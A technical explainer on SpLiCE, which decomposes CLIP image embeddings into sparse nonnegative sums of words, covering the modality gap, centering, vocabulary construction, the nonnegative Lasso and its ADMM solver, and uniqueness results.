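Schrodi and colleagues found another mismatch that no shift can fix. For each class in several datasets, they ranked the other classes by similarity, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings, and counted how many pairs of classes the two rankings put in opposite order. For CLIP, the share was 34% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 50% on CIFAR100 and on subsets of ImageNet. Unrelated rankings would differ on half the pairs, so by this measure the image and text embeddings have almost nothing in common in which classes they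 place close together. CLIP can still match images with class names well because matching requires only that each image be closest to its own class name, not that zebras have the same neighbours in both groups. But a solver relies on those neighbours when it looks for words to fill in what "zebra" leaves out, so the mismatch may contribute to odd choices such as "camels".

### Where the gap comes from

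Whether a shift can be enough also depends on what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attributed it to random initialization. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, two encoders initialized differently have different cones, and CLIP's training preserves the separation. If that were the whole explanation, the offset would have no meaning, and subtracting it would be harmless.

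Schrodi and colleagues dispute this account. In their experiments, the gap appeared even when training started without one. They attribute it to an imbalance of information between images and captions. A caption mentions only some of what is in a picture, so the image encoder cannot predict which details the matching text will contain. Matching pairs therefore cannot align perfectly, and the model compensates by making all images less similar to all texts. To test this, they made images of digits that differed in color, size and thickness, then changed how many of these attributes the captions named while keeping the images the same. They concluded that the missing information was the main cause of the gap.

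*The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) supports this with results on COCO. Weakening the link between individual images and captions, while keeping each caption in the right category, steadily widened the distance between the image and text means. Levi and Gilboa add that the offset seems useful to the model. When they moved the image embeddings towards or away from the origin, CLIP's training loss was lowest near the embeddings' original position.

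If the imbalance explanation is right, the gap exists because images contain more information than their captions. In that case, centering can correct the position of the image embeddings, but a short list of words will still lack the details that captions usually leave out.

Some later methods do more than shift the embeddings. In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtract a mean and then equalise the spread in every direction (whitening), which makes a tilted ellipsoid of embeddings closer to a sphere. They argue that the embeddings form many clusters of meaning, so no single center describes them well. Other methods learn a rotation from image embeddings to text embeddings or use canonical correlation analysis.

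### Using the COCO mean on other kinds of images

Bhalla and colleagues used the COCO mean for all their datasets, including faces and cars. COCO contains no X-rays or satellite images, and there seems to be no published test of how centering with its mean affects either. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) follow SpLiCE's centering in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, which includes the satellite dataset EuroSAT, but they evaluate explanations of classifiers, not the choice of mean.

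The evidence on whether the COCO mean works for satellite images is indirect and mixed. Sharma and Saxena compared the main direction of the gap across seven datasets, including the satellite dataset EuroSAT, and found it stable in 62 of 63 comparisons. The COCO mean should therefore remove a good part of the offset between satellite images and text. But the whole mean may not transfer even if the direction is stable. Dhimoïla and colleagues computed their means on LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, and used them to center other datasets. The distance between the image and text means fell to about 0.01 on LAION, but 0.34 to 0.51 remained on COCO and ImageNet, depending on the model. For the OpenCLIP model on COCO, the distance fell only from 0.71 to 0.47, leaving about two thirds of the gap.

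SpLiCE should suffer less from this, because it computes the concept mean on the same words it uses, so only the image mean can be wrong. Also, COCO and ImageNet both consist mostly of ordinary photographs. An X-ray is much further from the average COCO photograph than an ImageNet picture is, so the error would probably be larger for X-rays.

If the X-rays in a collection have the mean μ_xray, subtracting the COCO mean μ_img leaves the same extra vector, μ_xray − μ_img, in every one of them. The solver has to represent this vector with words, probably ones like "xray" and "blackandwhite" each time. Those words are correct, but the shared vector takes up much of the fixed length of z, which leaves less for what distinguishes one X-ray from another. With the ℓ1 penalty, small differences may get no words.

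Using the collection's own mean has the opposite problem. Suppose the toy photograph belongs to a collection of dog pictures whose mean is (0.48, 0, 0.8). Subtracting that mean leaves (0, 0.36, 0), and the decomposition is "grass" with a weight of 1. The word "dog" disappears from the list because every picture in the collection has a dog. This would help someone comparing X-rays from two hospitals, since the words would describe the differences. Someone who wants to know what an unfamiliar collection contains would do better with a general mean.

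## Choosing the vocabulary

A decomposition can use only the words in its vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that covers every concept CLIP could have learned, so they built it from the kind of captions CLIP models train on.

### From web captions to 15,000 concepts

The captions come from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanies them. (In their discussion of limitations, Bhalla and colleagues name LAION-5B instead, a larger collection.) The construction has four steps:

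1. Leave out captions that are not safe for work (NSFW), then count the words and two-word phrases in the rest.
2. Remove concepts until no two have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9.
3. Remove any phrase whose embedding has a similarity above 0.9 to the average of the embeddings of its two words.
4. Keep the 10,000 most frequent words and the 5,000 most frequent phrases that remain.

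The third step favors phrases whose meaning can't be built from their individual words. A sum can already express "red car" by giving weight to "red" and "car", but it can't express "hot dog" by giving weight to "hot" and "dog".

The threshold of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds, because all word embeddings are fairly similar before centering. When Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every concept in the vocabulary, a concept and its negation had an average similarity of 0.87, so many such pairs would pass the filter.

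Centering turns a similarity of s into roughly (s − m)/(1 − m), where m is the average similarity between concept embeddings. For antonyms, centering lowered the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.14, which implies that m is about 0.67. The filter's threshold of 0.9 then becomes about 0.7. So if the filter works on uncentered embeddings, as the order of the steps suggests, the finished dictionary can contain pairs of vectors with a similarity of about 0.7, and the solver has to choose between them.

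*FLiP* (2026) rebuilt a SpLiCE vocabulary from the transcripts in its own training data, using a different test for phrases. A phrase had to occur at least 20 times and have a pointwise mutual information of at least 1.5. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance, so the threshold is about three or four and a half times, depending on the logarithm's base. The final list had 6,500 words and 3,500 phrases. This test finds pairs that people habitually use together, whereas SpLiCE's third step finds pairs that CLIP encodes differently from their parts.

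### What the captions bring with them

The vocabulary is task-agnostic, so the same list serves for images of zebras, kitchens and cars. Because words are chosen by frequency, no expert or language model decides which concepts matter. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the decompositions can therefore reveal CLIP's biases and mistakes, with little influence from whoever chose the vocabulary.

Choosing words by their frequency in web captions also shapes the vocabulary. Much of the text next to images on the web is meant to sell something, and the vocabulary includes brand names. Among ImageNet's pictures of face powder, the fifth most common concept was "benefit", a cosmetics brand visible in the images. Someone who didn't know the brand would not understand why the word appeared.

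Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, found similar entries with GRACE, a method that learns to decompose embeddings from a large collection of images. Their vocabulary also came from captions. The concepts for rickshaws included "tokyo" and "fast delivery". The concept "casio g" ranked high for digital watches and digital clocks, but also for cassette players and oscilloscopes. It is presumably the start of "Casio G-Shock", cut off by a two-word limit. A test for words that often occur together would not remove it, since "casio" and "g" do.

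Kamiya and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words from LAION-400M and report that misspellings and other noise among them made some results harder to read. The NSFW filter also leaves fewer words for describing explicit images, which is a drawback for anyone checking a dataset for them.

An odd word in a decomposition can come from CLIP or its training data rather than from a poor choice of vocabulary. The seventh most common concept for ImageNet's kimono class was "doll", although every picture showed a real person. "Doll" is an ordinary word that belongs in a general vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute its weight to a bias in CLIP or in the captions CLIP learned from. Removing "doll" from the vocabulary would hide that association without changing CLIP.

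### Does it matter where the words come from?

For everyday objects, the source of the captions seems to make little difference. Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary in the same way from COCO's human-written captions. With 10,000 words each, the COCO and LAION vocabularies gave almost the same zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR100, and their reconstructions were about equally similar to the original embeddings. Cutting both vocabularies to 5,000 words left that similarity unchanged but lowered accuracy, possibly because the shorter lists lost some of the words that distinguish one class from another. CIFAR100's classes are mostly common things such as camels and kangaroos, so the test provides little evidence about rarer subjects.

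A list written by a language model did much worse than the LAION vocabulary on both measures. The list came from earlier work on concept bottleneck models, including IP-OMP. But the LAION vocabulary is also large and general, while the other list consists of descriptions written for particular classes, so we can't conclude from this result that language models are bad at choosing concepts.

Two later studies help separate these explanations. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, compared lists while keeping the rest of their method the same. To make their own list, they trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and had a vision-language model describe the images that most strongly activated each feature. A language model then summarised the descriptions as candidate concepts and discarded those that were not visible or not useful for the task. A greedy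 algorithm built the final list by adding, at each step, the concept that most reduced the reconstruction error.

Classifiers trained on these concepts were more accurate than classifiers trained on concepts a language model wrote without seeing any images, or on a core list from WordNet, a dictionary database. The comparison used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of bird photographs. Gong and colleagues note that language models tend to list things nobody can see in a picture, such as the taste of a food. In their user study, 39 volunteers also rated the concepts drawn from images as easier to identify visually.

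Peirone and colleagues had better results with a language model. They asked GPT-5.4 for an exhaustive list of concepts that might appear in videos of human activities and got 414. With this list, GRACE's similarity scores for pairs of videos matched human ratings slightly more closely than they did with 700 verbs and nouns from the dataset's official taxonomy. The full list of 2,139 frequent verbs and nouns from the captions gave the closest match. So a language model can write a reasonable vocabulary if asked for visible things.

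### Adding the answers

Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE had particular trouble with ImageNet, where many classes are animal species or breeds, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier", that are hard to describe in one or two common words. Adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary markedly improved zero-shot accuracy.

This improvement is partly a result of how the test works, because zero-shot classification compares the reconstruction with the embeddings of prompts such as "A photo of a red-breasted merganser". If the dictionary contains the vector for "red-breasted merganser" and the solver gives it most of the weight, the reconstruction will almost certainly be closest to that class. Much of the classification then happens during the decomposition, when the solver selects the right name from a list of 1,000.

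Whether the result still explains anything depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what the embedding contains learns something true from "red-breasted merganser". SpLiCE already describes common animals this way. "Zebra" is both an ImageNet class and a word in the general vocabulary, and using it to describe a picture of a zebra seems unobjectionable. By that standard, adding the rarer names only extends the same treatment to less common animals.

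But someone who wants to know why CLIP chose the class learns nothing from seeing its name again. SpLiCE described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". These words describe what makes the breed recognisable, since the dogs are black retrievers with curly, poodle-like fur. If the vocabulary had included "curly-coated retriever", the solver could have represented most of the embedding with that one name, and the fur and color might have disappeared from the list.

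Bhalla and colleagues noticed a milder form of this effect in the general vocabulary. Across several datasets, most of the concepts with nonzero weights were nouns. They suggest that many nouns include the information in adjectives and verbs, so that "lemon" is a shorter way to express "yellow" and "fruit". A short list will probably mention fewer attributes if the vocabulary contains more specific nouns.

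The class names also make the vocabulary more task-specific. ImageNet's names would help with the species in ImageNet, but a bird of another species might get the name of a similar one in the dataset. Removing the class names, including those already in the general vocabulary, may be more informative for auditing a dataset. The words in each decomposition would then have to come from the background, the object's appearance and CLIP's associations, the things an auditor is looking for.

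### How much of the vocabulary is redundant?

Even after filtering, the LAION vocabulary contains many groups of similar concepts. Peirone and colleagues clustered the concepts by their text embeddings and chose the number of clusters using a standard measure that compares how close each concept is to its own cluster and to the next nearest one. The best result was 120 clusters, with a median size of about 110 concepts. One cluster contained "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry", and another contained "staring", "gazing", "observing" and "admiring".

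The cluster sizes alone are weak evidence of redundancy, because dividing 15,000 concepts into 120 groups gives an average of 125 whatever the concepts are. The examples are more informative. "Staring" and "gazing" are near-synonyms, so a reader gains little from having both. But a pantry differs from a kitchen, and a list with only "kitchen" would be less precise. The filter that compares a phrase with the average of its words should remove phrases like "small kitchen", so it apparently misses some.

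Peirone and colleagues tested how far they could prune their video vocabulary of 2,139 verbs and nouns. They calculated how many independent directions account for a given share of the variation among the concept vectors (the sum of the squared singular values of the dictionary). They then selected that many concepts one at a time, each time adding the concept that those already chosen reproduced least accurately. Keeping 90% of the variation required 343 concepts, and keeping 50% required 79.

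They tested each vocabulary on ConVisBench, a set of 610 pairs of videos. People had rated how similar the videos in each pair were in main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. GRACE rated the same pairs by comparing the two videos' concept weights. The last column is the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, averaged over the five aspects and multiplied by 100.

| Vocabulary | Concepts | Correlation with human ratings |
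|---|---|---|
| Frequent verbs and nouns from captions | 2,139 | 56.3 |
| Pruned to 90% of the variation | 343 | 51.4 |
| Pruned to 50% of the variation | 79 | 42.1 |
| Official taxonomy of verbs and nouns | 700 | 51.0 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 52.3 |

When Peirone and colleagues removed 84% of the concepts, the correlation fell by only 4.9 points, so much of the vocabulary was redundant. Removing 96% lowered it by 14.2 points, a quarter of its original value, so their conclusion that they can compress the vocabulary heavily without a significant loss is generous. The taxonomy merges words such as "brush", "mop" and "scrub" into the single concept "clean", and it did no better than the pruned list of half its size. People seem to notice distinctions between near-synonyms when they compare videos.

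Pruning the vocabulary to 343 concepts also raised the 50 heaviest concepts' share of the total weight from 73% to 99%. Some increase is unavoidable with fewer concepts to choose from, but we would also expect this if the full vocabulary spread the weight for one idea over several similar words.

Gong and colleagues needed even fewer concepts for classification. Accuracy barely improved beyond 300 concepts and was already reasonable at 50. But they knew the classes in advance and trained a classifier for each dataset, so we can't infer from these results how many words are needed to describe arbitrary images.

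### When the right word is missing

An image can be reconstructed exactly even if the vocabulary is missing a word for something in it, as long as the concept vectors span all 512 dimensions. Before rescaling, the centered concept vectors add up to zero because we have subtracted their average, so the negative of any one vector is the sum of all the others. Nonnegative weights can therefore reach every point that weights of either sign could. Carathéodory's theorem implies that at most 512 words are enough to rebuild any embedding exactly. Most of those words would make no sense as a description, so a good vocabulary is one that lets a short list of words approximate the embedding closely.

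Poor coverage probably lowers accuracy most for fine-grained categories. Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE once with the LAION vocabulary and once with 18,490 concepts from machine-written captions of ImageNet pictures. Zero-shot accuracy differed by about one point or less on ImageNet and on a food dataset. On a dataset of 102 flower types, it was 25.1% with the LAION vocabulary and 32.1% with the ImageNet one, compared with 63.4% for CLIP's original embeddings. The difference between the vocabularies nearly disappeared in a version of GRACE that also learned from captions, so the vocabulary was not the only cause.

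The LAION words may cover satellite images poorly, but there is no clear proof. Kamiya and colleagues suggest this after decomposing the text prompts for each class before and after training adjusted them to a dataset. On average over 11 datasets, 1.6 of the ten heaviest words stayed in the top ten, compared with only 0.3 on EuroSAT, the satellite dataset. But training also raised accuracy by 60.3 percentage points on EuroSAT, more than on any other dataset, so the prompts themselves may have changed the most there. The vocabulary was also adequate for at least one class before training. The words for "Annual Crop Land" included "farmland" and "crops" before training, while its heaviest words afterwards included "defend" and "baseman".

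Some concepts need more than two words. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes directions inside CLIP's image encoder rather than embeddings of images. It takes its concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge with entries such as "barren trees in winter". Gong and colleagues use descriptions of similar length, such as "bird with ruffled feathers". A long phrase is more specific but can be wrong in more ways. For example, "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" was one of the three concepts that contributed most to correctly classifying a Tibetan terrier.

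The vocabulary can also be much larger. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses 98,619 words, selected for broad coverage with little overlap. It uses them only to name features that a model has already learned, by finding the words that activate each feature most. SpLiCE fits weights for the whole dictionary at once, so each added word makes the problem larger and may be a near-synonym of a word already included. Some later methods avoid fitting the whole dictionary by first retrieving a few candidates from a very large bank.

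For a specialist subject, replacing the vocabulary is more practical. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke et al., 2026) applied SpLiCE to location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Its vocabulary was the 2,000 most frequent one-word nouns in the captions of 10.5 million satellite and aerial images. The decompositions brought out details of cities for some encoders and climate or vegetation for others. GPT-4o wrote the captions, so the vocabulary contains the nouns it tends to use when describing a landscape.

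For most of the location encoders, Betti and colleagues also had to train a text encoder on those captions to bring the text and location embeddings into a shared space. With CLIP, anyone can add a technical term to the dictionary, but the term will help only if CLIP's text encoder represents its meaning well, and zero-shot CLIP is poor at detecting tumours.

The quality of the image descriptions can also limit accuracy. On satellite images, the classifiers of Gong and colleagues reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for an earlier method whose concepts came from a language model. On photographs of skin tumours, both methods reached 81.4%. Gong and colleagues think general-purpose models struggle to describe tumours in the right terminology. Some of the resulting concepts are vague. For example, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" was a top concept for both a harmless mole and a skin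 cancer.

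## Solving for a few nonnegative weights

Once the vocabulary is fixed, SpLiCE has to find a few of its 15,000 words whose weighted sum comes close to the image embedding. Ideally, it would find the shortest list that does. As before, z is the centered image embedding and the columns of C are the centered concept vectors, all of length one. Bhalla and colleagues write the ideal problem as

minimise ‖w‖₀ subject to cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε and w ≥ 0.

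‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights, and ε is a small tolerance. For example, with ε = 0.1, the sum must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the image embedding.

Finding the shortest list by trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 10³⁵ ways to choose ten words from 15,000. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that finding the shortest list is NP-hard in general when the sum must equal the target exactly, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

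### From counting words to adding up weights

The standard remedy is to penalise the sum of the weights, ‖w‖₁, instead of counting them. Bhalla and colleagues first turn the cosine requirement into something to maximise:

maximise cos(z, Cw) − λ‖w‖₁.

For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Writing σ for rescaling to length one, as before, we get the equivalent problem

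minimise ‖σ(Cw) − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁,

which is where the factor of 2 comes from. This version does not work yet. If we divide every weight by 1,000, σ(Cw) stays the same but the penalty becomes 1,000 times smaller. The penalty can therefore be made negligible without removing a single word, so it does nothing to shorten the list.

Bhalla and colleagues then drop the rescaling, giving as their reason that the problem is not convex. This also repairs the penalty:

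minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ subject to w ≥ 0.

Smaller weights now make the fit worse, because Cw falls short of z. Statisticians call this problem the nonnegative Lasso. It is convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving its answer can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

λ replaces the tolerance ε as the control on the balance. For a fixed λ, the number of words and the cosine vary between images. In one set of COCO examples, the lists ranged from 7 to 20 words.

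### When a word gets a weight

Let r = z − Cw be the residual, the part of the image that the current sum leaves out. Adding a tiny amount δ to the weight of concept i lowers the squared error by about 2δ(cᵢ · r) and raises the penalty by 2δλ. At the solution, no such change can help, so

- every word with a positive weight has cᵢ · r = λ, and
- every word with zero weight has cᵢ · r ≤ λ.

Because the problem is convex, the converse also holds, and any nonnegative w that meets both conditions is a solution.

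The second condition explains why most weights are exactly zero. The ℓ1 penalty grows at the same rate from the first bit of weight to the last, so a word that reduces the error only slightly keeps a weight of zero. If the penalty used squared weights, it would barely grow near zero, and every word that helped at all would get some weight. A penalty that raised the weights to a power below one would favor short lists even more strongly than ℓ1 does, but Bruckstein and colleagues point out that those problems are not convex and are very difficult to solve in general.

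### A dog on grass

Here is an example with only two dimensions, where the first stands for dogs and the second for grass:

- image: (0.8, 0.6)
- "dog": (1, 0)
- "puppy": (0.96, 0.28)
- "grass": (0, 1)

Ranking the words by their similarity to the image puts two names for the same thing at the top, "puppy" at 0.936 and "dog" at 0.8, followed by "grass" at 0.6.

We solve the problem with λ = 0.1, supposing that the answer uses "puppy" and "grass". Both words must then have an inner product of 0.1 with the residual r. For "grass", the inner product is the second entry of r, so r₂ = 0.1. For "puppy", it is 0.96r₁ + 0.28 × 0.1, so r₁ = 0.075. The sum Cw is then (0.8 − 0.075, 0.6 − 0.1) = (0.725, 0.5). Only "puppy" contributes to the first entry, so its weight is 0.725 / 0.96 = 0.755. It also contributes 0.211 to the second entry, which leaves a weight of 0.289 for "grass".

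We still have to check "dog". Its inner product with the residual is 0.075, which is below 0.1, so its weight of zero is correct. The solution is 0.755 "puppy" and 0.289 "grass", and the cosine between this weighted sum and the image is 0.999.

The same calculation for other values of λ gives:

| λ | "puppy" | "grass" | "dog" | Cosine with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.436 | 0 | 0 | 0.936 |
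| 0.3 | 0.599 | 0.132 | 0 | 0.987 |
| 0.1 | 0.755 | 0.289 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Nearly 0 | 0.833 | 0.367 | 0 | 1.000 |

"Grass" drops out when λ reaches about 0.47, and the list is empty from 0.936 upwards. "Dog" doesn't appear at any λ, even though the image is exactly 0.8 times "dog" plus 0.6 times "grass". This is because "puppy" equals 0.96 "dog" plus 0.28 "grass", so one unit of "puppy" replaces a total of 1.24 units of the other two, which reduces the penalty.

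If we remove "puppy" from the vocabulary and solve again with λ = 0.1, we get 0.7 "dog" and 0.5 "grass". The cosine is 0.9997, compared with 0.9992 for the solution with "puppy". The convex problem yields the solution with "puppy" when that word is available, despite the slightly worse match, because its weights add up to 1.04 instead of 1.2. The ideal problem would not determine which pair of words to use, since both can reproduce the image exactly.

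### Solving a thousand images at once

Bhalla and colleagues used the Lasso solver in scikit-learn, a Python library, for their experiments. For large datasets, they also wrote a version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) that processes images in batches on a GPU.

ADMM splits the problem into two easy parts. Minimising the squared error alone only requires solving linear equations. Applying the penalty and the ban on negative weights is also easy, because each weight can be treated separately. ADMM therefore keeps two copies of the weights, w for the first part and v for the second, and gradually forces them to agree. A third vector, u, accumulates the differences between them. The problem becomes

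minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖v‖₁ subject to w = v and v ≥ 0.

A positive constant ρ sets how strongly the method pulls the copies together. (This ρ is unrelated to the length called ρ in the discussion of centering.) Both v and u start at zero, and each round has three updates.

1. Choose w to minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + (ρ/2)‖w − v + u‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives (2CᵀC + ρI)w = 2Cᵀz + ρ(v − u), where I is the identity matrix.
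2. Choose v ≥ 0 to minimise 2λ‖v‖₁ + (ρ/2)‖w + u − v‖². For each word, this gives vᵢ = max(0, wᵢ + uᵢ − 2λ/ρ).
3. Replace u with u + w − v.

The updates printed in Bhalla and colleagues' appendix differ from these in two places. The first update has 2Cw where it should have 2Cᵀz, which can't be right because Cw has 512 entries and the vector added to it has 15,000. The second update uses a threshold of λ/ρ instead of 2λ/ρ. Using that threshold solves the problem with half the intended λ, which usually gives longer lists. In the example, the weights would be 0.794 and 0.328 instead of 0.755 and 0.289.

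We can confirm the threshold at the point where the updates stop changing anything. The two copies are then equal, and the first update gives uᵢ = (2/ρ)(cᵢ · r). The second update leaves a positive weight unchanged only if uᵢ = 2λ/ρ, so cᵢ · r = λ, as the optimality rule requires.

With ρ = 5, the value Bhalla and colleagues chose, the first round of the example sets w to 0.172 for "dog", 0.208 for "puppy" and 0.155 for "grass". The second update subtracts 2λ/ρ = 0.04 from each, so all three words are still in the list, but later rounds reduce "dog" to zero.

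The expensive part is inverting the matrix 2CᵀC + ρI, which has 15,000 rows and 15,000 columns. A standard identity, the Woodbury formula, avoids this:

(2CᵀC + ρI)⁻¹ = (1/ρ)[I − 2Cᵀ(2CCᵀ + ρI)⁻¹C].

The matrix to invert on the right is 512 by 512. The arithmetic needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so inverting this one takes about 25,000 times less arithmetic than inverting the full matrix. It doesn't depend on the image, so we invert it once and use the result for every round and every image. Each update of w then takes about 16 million multiplications per image, compared with 225 million if we multiplied by the full inverse.

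For a batch, we make the image embeddings the columns of one matrix and apply the same three updates to all the columns. Bhalla and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images and continued until, for every image, the difference between w and v was below 0.0001 and ρ times the last change in v was too. This took fewer than 1,000 rounds. We report v, because w can still contain tiny positive or negative values where v has exact zeros.

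On CIFAR100, Bhalla and colleagues found that ADMM and the scikit-learn solver gave about the same zero-shot accuracy and similarity to the original embeddings. We would expect this, because both solve the same convex problem and differ only in speed and in how precisely they reach the solution.

### The same λ in different software

Programs and papers scale the squared error differently, so the same penalty coefficient can have a very different effect. Kamiya and colleagues minimise half the squared error plus λ‖w‖₁, which is half of SpLiCE's objective, so λ means the same in both. Scikit-learn also halves the squared error, but then divides it by the number of entries in z, and it calls the coefficient α.

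| What the program minimises | Setting equivalent to λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ | λ = 0.2 |
| ½‖Cw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁ | λ = 0.2 |
| ‖Cw − z‖² + a‖w‖₁ | a = 0.4 |
| ‖Cw − z‖² / (2 × 512) + α‖w‖₁ | α = 0.00039 |

Setting scikit-learn's α to 0.2 would correspond to λ = 102, which would leave every list empty because no word can have a similarity above 1. Bhalla and colleagues' reported penalty of 0.2 to 0.3 must therefore be on another scale, but they don't specify whether it is λ or the coefficient 2λ. The safest way to reproduce their results is to adjust the penalty until the lists have the reported length of 5 to 20 words.

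The number of words with nonzero weights can vary greatly with λ. Kamiya and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and got about 450 words per trained text prompt, which they acknowledge is not a concise explanation.

### Choosing words one at a time

Matching pursuit, the greedy approach that IP-OMP uses, has no λ. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) describes a nonnegative version. Each step adds the word with the largest positive inner product with the residual, then refits all the weights by least squares without letting any fall below zero.

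In the example, the algorithm first picks "puppy" with a weight of 0.936, which leaves the residual (−0.099, 0.338). "Dog" now has a negative inner product with the residual, so the algorithm picks "grass" next. Refitting both weights gives 0.833 for "puppy" and 0.367 for "grass", which reproduces the image embedding exactly. The Lasso picks the same two words but shrinks their weights.

With the greedy method, we can ask for exactly ten words, and each step needs only one pass through the vocabulary and a small refit. But it chooses each word without accounting for the words it will add later. Refitting can reduce the weight of a poor early choice to zero, but by then the word has influenced later choices. The Lasso instead fits the weights of all the words together.

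*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a condition under which both matching pursuit and ℓ1 minimisation find the best representation of a vector that is an exact sparse sum. A dictionary meets this condition if its vectors are sufficiently dissimilar, but word dictionaries contain many near-synonyms. In the example, both methods choose "puppy" over "dog" for the same reason, so switching methods is unlikely to solve the problem.

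Voulgaris, Davies and Yaghoobi (2020) note in *DeepMP for Non-Negative Sparse Decomposition* that greedy methods do worse when the dictionary contains very similar vectors. To address this, they rewrote nonnegative matching pursuit as a neural network and trained it. The trained network recovered the exact solution significantly more often than untrained greedy methods did.

### The case against negative weights

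Suppose the vocabulary in the example contained only "dog" and "puppy". With negative weights allowed, 2.14 "puppy" minus 1.26 "dog" reproduces the image exactly. The subtraction cancels much of what the two words share and leaves the small amount of grass in "puppy". But a reader would interpret the result as a puppy that is not a dog, which is absurd. With nonnegative weights, the best fit is "puppy" alone, which leaves out the grass but makes sense.

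Negative weights are harder to interpret because subtracting a word such as "day" adds very little of its opposite, "night". Subtraction would amount to adding the opposite only if antonyms had a cosine near −1. In the antonym test by Bhalla and colleagues, the average cosine after centering was 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so −1 is about five standard deviations below the average.

Giving a word a negative weight is not equivalent to putting "not" in front of it. The text encoder places "not day" near "day", whereas a negative weight on "day" moves the sum in the opposite direction. Even after centering, concepts and their "not" versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, higher than the average for a COCO photograph and its own caption.

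Bhalla and colleagues also ran SpLiCE with negative weights allowed. The reconstructions became slightly more similar to the original embeddings, but the chosen concepts matched human captions less well, because many of the negatively weighted concepts were absent from the image. The small gain in similarity makes sense, since nonnegative weights on a centered vocabulary can reproduce any embedding if enough concepts are used. Negative weights can only reduce the number of concepts needed or the penalty.

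The comparison with captions is less fair. Bhalla and colleagues counted every concept with a nonzero weight, so a negative weight on "witch" counted the same as a positive one. People rarely write captions about what is missing, so this measure would penalise negative weights even if they were accurate. The antonym test is stronger evidence because it shows that a negative weight has no dependable meaning.

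### Is there only one answer?

For a given image, vocabulary and λ, the Lasso almost always has a single solution. Any two solutions must have the same sum Cw, because otherwise their average would be better than both. They can differ only in how they divide that sum among words whose inner product with the residual is exactly λ. For example, if the vocabulary contained "puppy" twice, any split of its weight between the two copies would be equally good. Such exact ties are very unlikely with real embeddings, so running the solver twice gives the same list.

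A small change to the vectors can still produce a different list. Suppose the vector for "puppy" is one degree away from "dog", on the side nearer to "grass". The solution then contains "puppy" and not "dog". If we move "puppy" to one degree on the other side of "dog", the solution contains "dog" and not "puppy". The sum Cw hardly changes, but one of its two words is different. So a slight association between puppies and lawns in the captions CLIP learned from could determine whether the list contains "dog" or "puppy".

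Theorems about sparse solutions can guarantee that no other list is as short, but only for dictionaries with dissimilar vectors. They use the mutual coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns of the dictionary. If a list of words reproduces a vector exactly and has fewer than

(1 + 1/μ) / 2

words, then it is the shortest possible. *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data* applies this theorem to choosing among genes, where there are likewise far more candidates than measurements.

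SpLiCE's vocabulary filter allows similarities of up to 0.9. At μ = 0.9 the bound is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only lists of one word. If centering lowers μ to about 0.7, the bound rises to 1.21, which still covers only one word. Covering lists of two would require μ below one third. No choice of words could extend the guarantee to 30, because 15,000 vectors cannot all be close enough to right angles in 512 dimensions. The Welch bound, a lower limit on μ, is 0.043 for a dictionary of this size, and that would cover at most 12 words.

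The guarantee is pessimistic, since one pair of near-synonyms makes it useless for the whole vocabulary. Bruckstein and colleagues also give a stronger test based on the spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If an exact solution uses fewer than half that many words, it is the shortest. For random vectors with 512 entries, the spark is 513, so the test would cover lists of up to 256 words.

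However, computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the shortest list, and the guarantee applies only to exact sums. A short list of words only approximates a CLIP embedding, and many other lists may come about as close. For example, if two words have a similarity of 0.7 and one has a weight of 0.1, replacing that word with the other moves the sum by only 0.08, while z has length one.

### Does nonnegativity narrow the choice?

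Requiring nonnegative weights rules out many alternative solutions, and with some dictionaries it rules out all but one. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky proved in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (2008) that a sufficiently sparse nonnegative solution is the only nonnegative solution if some vector h has a positive inner product with every column of the dictionary. This means that all the word vectors lie on the same side of some plane through the origin.

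In *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) showed that a nonnegative solution can be unique only if this condition holds, and that the condition fails whenever some weighted average of the columns, with nonnegative weights, equals zero.

SpLiCE's centered dictionary always has such an average. Let nᵢ be the length of concept i's vector after we subtract the concept mean and before we rescale it. The unscaled vectors add up to zero, so

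n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … = 0, with every nᵢ positive.

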